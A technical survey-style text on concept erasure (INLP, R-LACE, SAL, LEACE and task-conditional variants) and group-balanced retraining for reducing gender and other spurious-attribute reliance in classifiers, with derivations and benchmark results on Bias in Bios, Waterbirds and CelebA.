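The best-known eraser is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*. It starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender from the representation. The classifier's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction along which it reads gender, and INLP subtracts every vector's component along that direction:

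$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{P}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{P}=\mathbf{I}-\frac{\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^{\top}}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{w}}$$

Now $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}'=0$ for every person, so this classifier gives men and women the same score. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors can usually still predict gender from another direction. INLP removes that direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender. Each direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so for an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension. To repair a profession classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues keep the network fixed, apply the projection to its final representation and refit the last layer.

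To remove gender within individual professions as well, they trained each round's gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession. They used this version on all 28 professions in Bias in Bios, with three representations of each biography: its word counts, the sum of its FastText word vectors, and the final vector from BERT. The gap is the root mean square of the differences in true positive rate between genders.

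| Representation | Rounds | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2 → 80.1 | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1 → 73.0 | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by more than five points in each case. With word counts, the gap fell less and accuracy rose slightly. Word counts also make it possible to see which words the edit affected. The weights for "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, but the weights for some words with no apparent link to gender also changed a lot, perhaps because of chance correlations in the data.

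### Why INLP takes so many rounds

The direction that best predicts gender is usually the wrong one to remove. Suppose that the average vectors of women and men differ by $(1,1)$, and that within each gender the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. A good classifier gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, so its weights are proportional to $(1,\tfrac14)$. INLP removes that direction and leaves only $(1,-4)$. Women and men still have different averages along $(1,-4)$, so a new classifier can predict gender again. Removing $(1,1)$ would have left $(1,-1)$, along which the two averages are equal.

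*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves that, for linear regression, the single direction whose removal makes the regression useless is $\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$, the covariance between the inputs and the attribute. Here the rows of $\mathbf{X}$ are the vectors and $\mathbf{z}$ lists the attribute values. INLP instead removes the direction of the regression weights, $(\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$, so it needs more rounds to remove what remains.

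*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem geometrically. INLP often uses a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest margin between two classes. The direction it finds depends mainly on the points near the boundary, so it may not reflect where most of the men and women lie.

INLP's extra rounds also remove information unrelated to gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked up the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after each edit. INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbours, compared with 8 for a single well-chosen projection.

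They also explain the improvement in word similarity mentioned earlier, from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP. One projection to remove gender, followed by 34 random ones, raised it to 0.478 on average. Random projections alone raised it to 0.447, so the improvement came mostly from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender. Any experiment that uses INLP to find out what a model needs gender for has the same problem, since some of the effect will come from the other dimensions that INLP removes.

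### Removing one or two directions

Ravfogel and colleagues' second method, R-LACE, searches for the best projection directly. It sets up a contest between a classifier with weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, which tries to predict the attribute $z_n$ of each example, and a projection $\mathbf{P}$ that may remove only $k$ dimensions and tries to make the classifier fail:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}\;\max_{\mathbf{P}}\;\sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\;\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{x}_n\big)$$

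Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. The set of allowed projections is hard to optimise over because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages (the R stands for "relaxed"). It alternates between improving the classifier and improving the projection.

In a test of R-LACE on Bias in Bios, BERT was kept fixed and the profession classifier was refitted after each edit. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.52 per cent accuracy.

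| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32 | 79.14 | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98 | 79.09 | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21 | 71.94 | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48 | 78.86 | 0.109 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.77 | 77.28 | 0.102 |

Erasing a single R-LACE direction hid gender from linear classifiers as well as erasing a hundred INLP directions did, and it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2, but the gap fell by only a quarter. When Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the professions before erasure, the gap fell even less, from 0.123 to 0.117, although erasing one direction lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.89 to 54.59 per cent. They conclude that the link between the recoverability of gender and the gap is not clear-cut.

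Mean projection, from Haghighatkhah and colleagues, is much simpler. It averages the vectors for women and the vectors for men, then projects out the difference between the two averages. On word vectors, one such projection reduced a gender classifier to 50.6 per cent accuracy, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level.

On the biographies, they used one projection for each profession, based on the difference between men and women within it, so the edit removes up to 28 directions. With BERT, mean projection gave a profession accuracy of 75.2 per cent and reduced the gap by 52.2 per cent, compared with 74.7 and 64.3 per cent for INLP. With FastText, mean projection did slightly better on both measures. They also report that with word counts it cut the gap to 0.001, which is hard to believe because some professions are so small that chance differences between men and women in the test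 data should produce a larger gap.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL computes the covariance between each coordinate of the representation and the attribute, uses a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly they vary with the attribute, and removes the top few. On BERT representations of biographies, removing two directions lowered the gap from 0.21 to 0.09 and profession accuracy from 80 to 78 per cent. INLP lowered the gap to 0.06, but accuracy fell to 69 per cent. SAL took 0.35 seconds to fit, and INLP took 35 minutes.

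SAL had to remove two directions from word vectors to erase gender, although in theory one should be enough for an attribute with two values. A classifier could still predict gender perfectly after the first direction was removed, and its accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent only after the second was removed. This may be because the formula assumes that the vectors have an average of zero. If the actual vectors were not centred, the first direction could mostly reflect the average that men and women share, leaving the difference between them for the second.

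### Deriving LEACE

Mean projection works because of a general fact that *LEACE* proves. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. Let $z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, let $p$ be the share of women, and let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ be the average vectors of women and men. The covariance between the representation and gender is

$$\mathbf{a}=\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x},z)=p(1-p)\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)$$

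This is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. We still need to show that the averages are equal exactly when no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness.

If the average vectors for women and men are equal, no linear predictor of gender can beat a constant under any convex loss, such as the logistic loss. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss on women is at least the loss it would have if every woman had the average woman's vector, and the same is true for men. Since the two average vectors are equal, this lower bound is the loss of a predictor that gives everyone the same output.

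For the other direction, suppose that a constant is the best linear predictor under the logistic loss. Its weights are zero, and it predicts $p$ for every example. Since no small change to the weights can reduce the loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. That gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(p-z)\mathbf{x}]=-\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x},z)$, so the covariance must be zero.

An edit of the form $\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{P}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$ changes the covariance from $\mathbf{a}$ to $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{a}$, so it achieves linear guardedness if and only if $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{0}$. Many edits satisfy this, including the useless one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance $\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|^2$. Its formula is

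$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{W}^{+}\,\mathbf{P}_{\mathbf{W}\mathbf{a}}\,\mathbf{W}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the overall average and $\mathbf{W}$ is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ of the representation. Whitening gives the data uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. $\mathbf{P}_{\mathbf{W}\mathbf{a}}$ keeps only the component along $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{a}$, the one whitened direction that varies with gender. $\mathbf{W}^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

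We can show that no smaller edit works by rotating the whitened coordinates so that the first one, $u_1$, lies along $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{a}$ and no other coordinate covaries with gender. Each entry of the centred vector is a weighted sum of these coordinates, $x_i=\sum_j A_{ij}u_j$, and a linear edit replaces the weights $A_{ij}$ with other weights $B_{ij}$. Because the $u_j$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change to that entry is $\sum_j (B_{ij}-A_{ij})^2$. Guardedness requires $B_{i1}=0$, so the sum is smallest when all the other weights stay the same. This holds for each entry separately, so the same edit is smallest even if some entries count for more than others.

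For an attribute with two values the formula becomes simpler. Let $\mathbf{w}=\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{a}$, which is the direction that a least-squares regression uses to predict gender. One round of INLP with this regression, mean projection and LEACE can then be written alike:

$$\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{w}\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}, \qquad \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{a}\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}}, \qquad \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{a}\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}}$$

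INLP subtracts along the predictor's direction, which generally leaves some difference between the averages. Mean projection and LEACE subtract along the difference between the averages, so one step removes it. LEACE uses the gender predictor to set how much it subtracts from each vector.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small example. Let $x_1$ and $z$ be independent variables, each equal to $\pm 1$, and let $x_2=x_1+z$. An orthogonal projection has to delete $x_2$, which changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, the best guess at $x_2$ that doesn't involve $z$, which reduces the average change to 1.

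Mean projection and LEACE preserve the same linear information, namely every weighted sum $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}=0$, so a linear classifier refitted without a penalty on its weights would make the same predictions after either. If the rest of a network stays as it was, though, a smaller edit does less harm. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. However, LEACE's projection can lengthen vectors. In some models they grew until the computation broke down, and Belrose and colleagues had to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection to prevent it.

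On the BERT biographies, LEACE removed one dimension and lowered profession accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Refitting raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but also brought back much of the gap, as described earlier.

LEACE needs attribute labels only to fit the eraser, which then works on new biographies whose gender nobody has recorded. Belrose and colleagues also derive an oracle version, which makes a still smaller edit but needs the attribute label of every example it edits:

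$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{xz}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{zz}^{+}\,(z-\mathbb{E}[z])$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{xz}$ is the covariance between the representation and the attribute, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{zz}$ is the variance of the attribute. With two genders, this amounts to subtracting the women's average from each woman's vector and the men's average from each man's, then adding the overall average to every vector. A recruiter using this method would need to know every applicant's gender.

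### What happens when the attribute and the task are correlated

None of these formulas uses the task label, so an eraser cannot separate gender from anything that varies with gender in the data used to fit it, including profession.

A two-dimensional example makes the cost easy to calculate. Let the task label $y$ and the attribute $z$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. The representation has one coordinate for each, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5:

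$$x_1=y+\text{noise}, \qquad x_2=z+\text{noise}$$

A perfect eraser would remove $x_2$ and keep $x_1$. But the covariance of the representation with $z$ is $\mathbf{a}=(r,1)$, because $x_1$ also varies with $z$ whenever $r$ isn't zero. The only direction orthogonal to $\mathbf{a}$ is $(1,-r)$, so all that remains after erasure is

$$x_1-r\,x_2=y-r\,z+\text{noise}$$

where the noise now has standard deviation $0.5\sqrt{1+r^2}$. Take $r=0.8$. In the group with $y=z=1$, the remaining number averages $1-0.8=0.2$, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.64. It falls on the correct side of zero 62 per cent of the time. In the group with $y=1$ and $z=-1$, it averages 1.8 and is almost always on the correct side.

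The table shows the accuracy on each pair of groups when the eraser and the classifier are both fitted at a given correlation. The unedited classifier is a least-squares fit. In the biographies, the groups with $y=z$ are the male professors and female nurses, who benefited from the correlation before erasure.

| Correlation $r$ | No erasure, $y=z$ | No erasure, $y\neq z$ | LEACE, $y=z$ | LEACE, $y\neq z$ |
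|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 0.5 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 81.4 | 99.6 |
| 0.8 | 99.4 | 89.9 | 62.3 | 99.8 |
| 0.95 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 52.9 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | undefined |

At $r=0.8$, erasure lowers worst-group accuracy from 90 to 62 per cent, and the groups that had the highest accuracy now have the lowest. Training the classifier on better data afterwards doesn't help, because only one direction is left for it to use. The oracle version leaves $y-0.8z$ with the original amount of noise, which raises worst-group accuracy only to 66 per cent.

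At $r=1$, the remaining number, $x_1-x_2$, is pure noise on the training data. The last entry is undefined because those data don't determine whether a positive value should mean $y=1$ or $y=-1$.

A real representation has hundreds of dimensions, but it is subject to a similar constraint. Write $\mathbf{m}_{yz}$ for the average edited vector of each group. Setting the average for $z=+1$ equal to the average for $z=-1$ gives

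$$(1+r)\,(\mathbf{m}_{++}-\mathbf{m}_{--})=(1-r)\,(\mathbf{m}_{+-}-\mathbf{m}_{-+})$$

At $r=0.8$, the averages of the two formerly favoured groups must therefore be one-ninth as far apart as those of the other two groups, however many dimensions there are. Extra dimensions can compensate only by reducing the noise. At $r=1$, the formerly favoured groups have the same average, so linear erasure fitted on the ambiguous set erases the task.

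In the tweet experiments in *Null It Out*, INLP lowered accuracy when the attribute was moderately correlated with the task label. The task was to classify sentiment as positive or negative, and the attribute was whether the tweet's author wrote African American English or Standard American English, as inferred from the author's neighbourhood. In the most skewed version, 80 per cent of positive tweets were in African American English and 80 per cent of negative ones were in Standard American English, so $r=0.6$. INLP lowered the gap in that version from 0.45 to 0.15 and sentiment accuracy from 84 to 67 per cent. When sentiment and dialect were uncorrelated, it lowered accuracy by only one point.

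Shao and colleagues repeated the test on evaluation data with equal numbers from every group. At $r=0.6$, INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52 per cent, which is close to chance, so its gap of 0.01 is uninformative. SAL with two directions kept accuracy at 72 per cent, the same as before the edit, and lowered the gap from 0.40 to 0.18. Much of the accuracy loss at this correlation therefore comes from INLP's extra rounds, and erasing fewer directions avoids it.

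Fitting the eraser on different data, with $r=0$, avoids the problem. The covariance vector is then $(0,1)$, so the eraser removes $x_2$ and keeps $x_1$, and every group scores about 98 per cent. This works even if the classifier is then trained on the ambiguous set, because $x_1$ is the only feature left.

### Preserving the task or erasing within each class

Several newer methods also use the task labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SPLINCE as a method that keeps linear guardedness but also requires the edit to preserve the covariance between the representation and the task label. In the notation above, it requires both $\mathbf{P}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x},z)=\mathbf{0}$ and $\mathbf{P}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x},y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x},y)$.

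This helps only in some cases. In the two-dimensional example, the first condition already leaves only $x_1-r\,x_2$. SPLINCE makes this value larger, but a refitted classifier still gets 62 per cent on the formerly favoured groups at $r=0.8$. In more dimensions, if SPLINCE removes only the one direction that guardedness requires, it leaves the same linear information as LEACE, so an unpenalised linear classifier would again make the same predictions with either method. SPLINCE can make a difference when nobody refits the classifier, or when training penalises large weights, because the task signal keeps its original strength.

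Erasing within each task class makes male and female nurses the same on average, and likewise male and female professors, rather than making men and women the same on average over everybody. In the example, the groups within each class differ by $(0,2)$, so the eraser removes $x_2$ and every group scores 98 per cent at any correlation below 1.

He and colleagues show that the two goals conflict. Suppose that men and women have the same average within each class, $\mathbf{m}_1$ for nurses and $\mathbf{m}_0$ for professors. If a share $\pi_1$ of the women and a share $\pi_0$ of the men are nurses, the overall averages of women and men differ by

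$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)\,(\mathbf{m}_1-\mathbf{m}_0)$$

This is also zero only if profession and gender are unrelated or nurses and professors have the same average. In the second case, no linear information about profession is left. So when the labels are correlated, an eraser that works on the pooled data must either destroy the linear task signal or leave gender readable within classes.

The example shows the second outcome. After LEACE at $r=0.8$, people with $y=1$ average 0.2 if $z=1$ and 1.8 if $z=-1$. If the two groups are equally common, a threshold halfway between these averages identifies $z$ correctly for 89 per cent of these people, although no linear probe can find $z$ in the pooled data. He et al. call this conditional leakage. They distinguish it from the information about gender that profession alone provides, which erasure within classes deliberately leaves in place. Such an eraser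 would therefore wrongly appear to fail if the probe for gender were run on the pooled data, so the probe should be run within each profession.

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) is a closed-form variant of LEACE that removes the differences within classes. It uses the same projection for everyone, so it can be applied to a new person without knowing their profession. In tests on four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, conditional leakage remained in all four models after ordinary LEACE. The results of a pooled test and a test within classes differed more when the two attributes were more strongly correlated. TC-LEACE improved task performance mostly for the strongly correlated pairs.

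They also tested three models on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE had looked successful on the pooled data because an attacker using the edited vectors predicted the tube less well than one who knew only the diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the task performance that LEACE had lost, and its conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

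He and colleagues focus mainly on the privacy of shared medical data, and they measure how well scores rank positive examples above negative ones. Their results support the explanation of what goes wrong with LEACE, but don't directly show that erasure within classes raises worst-group accuracy.

Older results on Bias in Bios offer some indirect support. INLP and mean projection both erased within classes, INLP by choosing a random profession in each round and mean projection by using a separate direction for each profession. With a refitted classifier on BERT vectors, they cut the gap by 48 and 52 per cent. The versions of R-LACE and LEACE that used pooled data and one direction cut it by only 25 and 20 per cent. SAL is an exception, as it also used pooled data but cut the gap by 57 per cent with two directions. The experiments also differ in their data and preprocessing, so the comparison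 is only suggestive.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to separate the task from the attribute before erasing anything. They measure the overlap between the two by erasing the attribute with LEACE and seeing what fraction of the task's predictability is lost. If predictability is measured by the variance that a linear fit explains, the loss in the two-dimensional example is 80 per cent at $r=0.8$. They then train a transformation of the representation that reduces the overlap, and apply an existing eraser to the result. They report that this raised worst-group accuracy by 21.89 points on average, with about the same amount of the attribute still recoverable. That is a large gain in the measure that matters most for repairing a classifier, which the evidence for TC-LEACE does not cover.

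None of these methods can work from the ambiguous set alone. When the correlation is perfect, $y$ and $z$ have the same covariance with the representation, so SPLINCE would have to both preserve a vector and set it to zero. Erasure within classes needs the difference between male and female nurses, but the set contains no male nurses. He et al. therefore assume that all four groups occur. Pont and Garth's transformation can't reduce the overlap, because any edit that hides one of two identical labels from a linear probe also hides the other.

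Fitting the eraser on other data can still work. LEACE doesn't use task labels, so the gender labels could come from biographies in other occupations, as long as gender in those biographies isn't correlated with whatever distinguishes nurses from professors. This assumes the model represents gender in much the same way for physicians and teachers as for nurses and professors, and checking that requires some labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors.

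## Retraining on group-balanced data

A developer with labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors can also train the classifier on them directly. Once the groups are balanced, gender no longer helps the classifier predict profession. This method does not require interpreting features or removing information about gender from the representation.

### Why balance removes the incentive

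The two-coordinate example from the previous section, with $x_1=y+\text{noise}$ and $x_2=z+\text{noise}$, shows how this works. Each coordinate has variance 1.25, and if the task label $y$ and the attribute $z$ have correlation $r$, solving the least-squares equations gives weights in the proportion

$$w_1 : w_2 = (1.25-r^2) : 0.25\,r$$

At $r=0.8$ this is 0.61 to 0.20. The classifier uses the attribute because $x_1$ is noisy and $x_2$ helps predict $y$ on such data. Using it produced the accuracies given earlier, 99.4 per cent where $y=z$ and 89.9 per cent where they differ.

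Among 1,000 people at this correlation, the two large groups have 450 people each and the two small groups have 50 each. Keeping only 50 people from every group brings $r$ to zero, and so does counting each person in the small groups nine times. The weight on $x_2$ is then zero, and accuracy is 97.7 per cent in all four groups.

The attribute is as easy to recover as before, because the sign of $x_2$ still matches $z$ for 97.7 per cent of people. Refitting the classifier on the original 1,000 people would restore the old weights. Similarly, the gap returned when Orgad and colleagues gave their subsampled model a new last layer.

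At $r=1$, as in the ambiguous set, the small groups have no examples to keep or to count more often. Balancing therefore requires some examples that break the correlation.

### Subsampling, reweighting and group DRO

Subsampling here means cutting every group to the size of the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from small groups more often, or multiplies their loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

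$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. During training, the weights shift towards the groups with the highest current loss. A small group with low loss therefore gets little weight, whereas the other two methods weight all groups equally.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on four standard datasets:

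- Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the attribute is whether the background shows land or water.
- CelebA, the celebrity photographs, has blond hair as its task and gender as its attribute.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The attribute is the presence of a negation such as "never".
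- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. The attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity.

The researchers retrained the whole network each time and tried 50 settings for each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage. Class reweighting equalises only the task classes, so it needs no attribute labels for training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
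|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2 and group DRO 81.3. Subsampling was also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that simple balancing performs about as well as the more complex methods, and recommended trying subsampling first.

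The drawback of subsampling is that it throws away data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so subsampling leaves 224 out of 4,795. On MultiNLI it leaves about 9,100 sentence pairs out of 206,000. Few pairs in the full MultiNLI set contain a negation, so a network has to learn the real task anyway, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that losing the data then hurts performance more than removing the correlation helps.

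Reweighting avoids this loss but repeats the same few examples many times. For the 56 images to count as much as the largest group in Waterbirds, a network has to see each of them about 62 times as often as each image in that group. It can memorise them without learning anything that carries over to new birds. Reweighting may also have no effect on the boundary a linear classifier ends up with. If a line can separate the classes perfectly and training has no penalty on the weights, the classifier converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Counting an example nine times doesn't move that boundary, but subsampling can, because it may remove some of the closest examples.

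Early stopping and strong penalties on the weights prevent much of this damage. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models trained without them, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) similarly found that worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and CivilComments when they repeated minority examples or multiplied the loss on them.

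### Retraining only the last layer

A network has millions of weights to learn, but its last layer is only a linear classifier. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed balancing the data only for that layer. They call the method deep feature reweighting, and it works as follows:

1. Train the whole network as usual on all the training data, without balancing anything.
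2. Discard the last layer and compute the vectors that fed into it for a separate, held-out set of examples with group labels. Rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to this balanced subset, with an $\ell_1$ penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
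5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

The balanced subsets are small. On Waterbirds the smallest held-out group has 133 images, so each fit uses 532 images to choose weights for 2,048 coordinates. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9 to 87.7 per cent. On CelebA the smallest group is 182 blond men, which gives 728 photographs per fit. Finding those 182 men requires gender labels for all 3,056 blond people in the held-out set.

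The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The held-out data are the validation sets that come with the two datasets.

| Treatment | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Group DRO on the whole network | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| New last layer, balanced held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| New last layer, balanced training data | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| Ordinary training without the minority groups | 31.9 | 21.7 |
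| The same network, new last layer, balanced training data | 89.9 | 89.0 |

Training a new last layer worked about as well as group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so the difference between 88.3 and 88.9 per cent amounts to about one photograph. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent on CelebA. Some loss is normal, because the attribute did help classify the larger groups.

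The last two rows are the most relevant to the ambiguous set. On Waterbirds, removing both minority groups leaves only birds on their usual backgrounds, so background and bird type coincide perfectly. The network trained on those images got 31.9 per cent on its worst group, but its representation still distinguished the birds well enough for a new last layer to reach 89.9 per cent. Ambiguous data can therefore be good enough to train the representation, even though they don't determine which feature the last layer should use. The oracle in the SHIFT experiment depends on this too.

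Networks do not always learn the task this well, and a new last layer can only reweight what the representation already contains. Kirichenko and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour predicted the digit's class, and trained a small network from scratch. When colour and class coincided perfectly, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0 to 77.3 per cent, well short of the 94.5 per cent the network reached when colour was random. On Waterbirds, a network not pretrained on a large general collection of images reached only 53.9 per cent with a new last layer.

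Retraining more of the network on the balanced held-out set gave worse results. Refitting the last block of layers gave 90.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.0 on CelebA, and training every layer from scratch gave 35.6 and 77.8. A few hundred images are enough to choose among features the network has already learned, but not to learn new ones.

The new layer also needs examples that the network has not trained on. On CelebA, retraining the layer on a balanced subset of the training data gave 80.7 per cent, and using held-out data gave 88.3. The network has adjusted to the minority examples in its training data, so their vectors differ from those of new minority examples. This explains how the network that never trained on blond men could end up with the better classifier for them, since the blond men used to retrain its last layer were new to the network.

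### Where the improvement comes from

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that training a new last layer on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy even when those data were as unbalanced as the original training data. If this "free lunch", as they called it, were real, nobody would need group labels or more balanced data, so Hill and colleagues, who include LaBonte, set out to explain it.

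Hill and colleagues' first hypothesis was neural collapse, but they saw none on any of the four datasets, even after three times the usual number of training steps. In neural collapse, long training pulls the vectors of all the examples in a class towards the class average. That average mostly reflects the majority group, which could have misled the original last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed in this way, so a new last layer trained on them might have found a better boundary.

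They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the data used to train the network and the data used to retrain the last layer, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when its data were better balanced than the network's. When its data were less balanced, accuracy fell.

The apparent gain had ordinary causes. For Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues took their held-out data from the validation set, where half of the birds of the more common type have the unusual background, compared with only 5 per cent in the training set. For CelebA and CivilComments, they compared the new last layer with networks already damaged by training on repeated examples.

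This revises the explanation of the method but supports its main recommendation, to use the available group labels for a balanced held-out set. Hill and colleagues still regard deep feature reweighting as the likely upper limit for last-layer methods that lack group labels. Equal group sizes are not always best, though. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, which they explain by citing an earlier finding that this dataset needs more majority examples. Preprocessing the last layer's inputs may also matter. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) recommends whitening, a transformation that LEACE also uses.

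### Guessing the groups

Several methods try to find the minority examples without attribute labels. Class reweighting relies on the small groups being in a small class. This is true of blond men in CelebA, but reweighting would have no effect on a dataset with equal numbers of nurses and professors.

Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues (2021), trains a network briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times, up to 100 in the settings Idrissi and colleagues tried. The method assumes that the briefly trained network relies on the attribute, so that its errors are mostly minority examples. On the ambiguous set, a classifier that relies on gender makes almost no errors, and those few are on mislabelled or unusual biographies. Repeating them would not teach the second network to ignore gender.

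Automatic feature reweighting (Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to the last layer alone. It gives each held-out example $i$ the weight

$$\omega_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma\,\hat{p}_i}$$

where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in its class and $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class. With $\gamma=4$, for example, an example with $\hat{p}=0.05$ counts about 37 times as much as one with $\hat{p}=0.95$ from the same class. With $\gamma=0$, the formula reduces to class reweighting. Selective last-layer fine-tuning, from LaBonte and colleagues (2023), instead chooses examples for the new layer by disagreement between models. It assumes that models disagree mainly about minority examples. Hill and colleagues describe both methods as ways of balancing the groups with a substitute for the labels.

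A high loss or a disagreement can also occur because an example is hard or has the wrong task label. If the label is wrong, all of these methods would emphasise the mistake.

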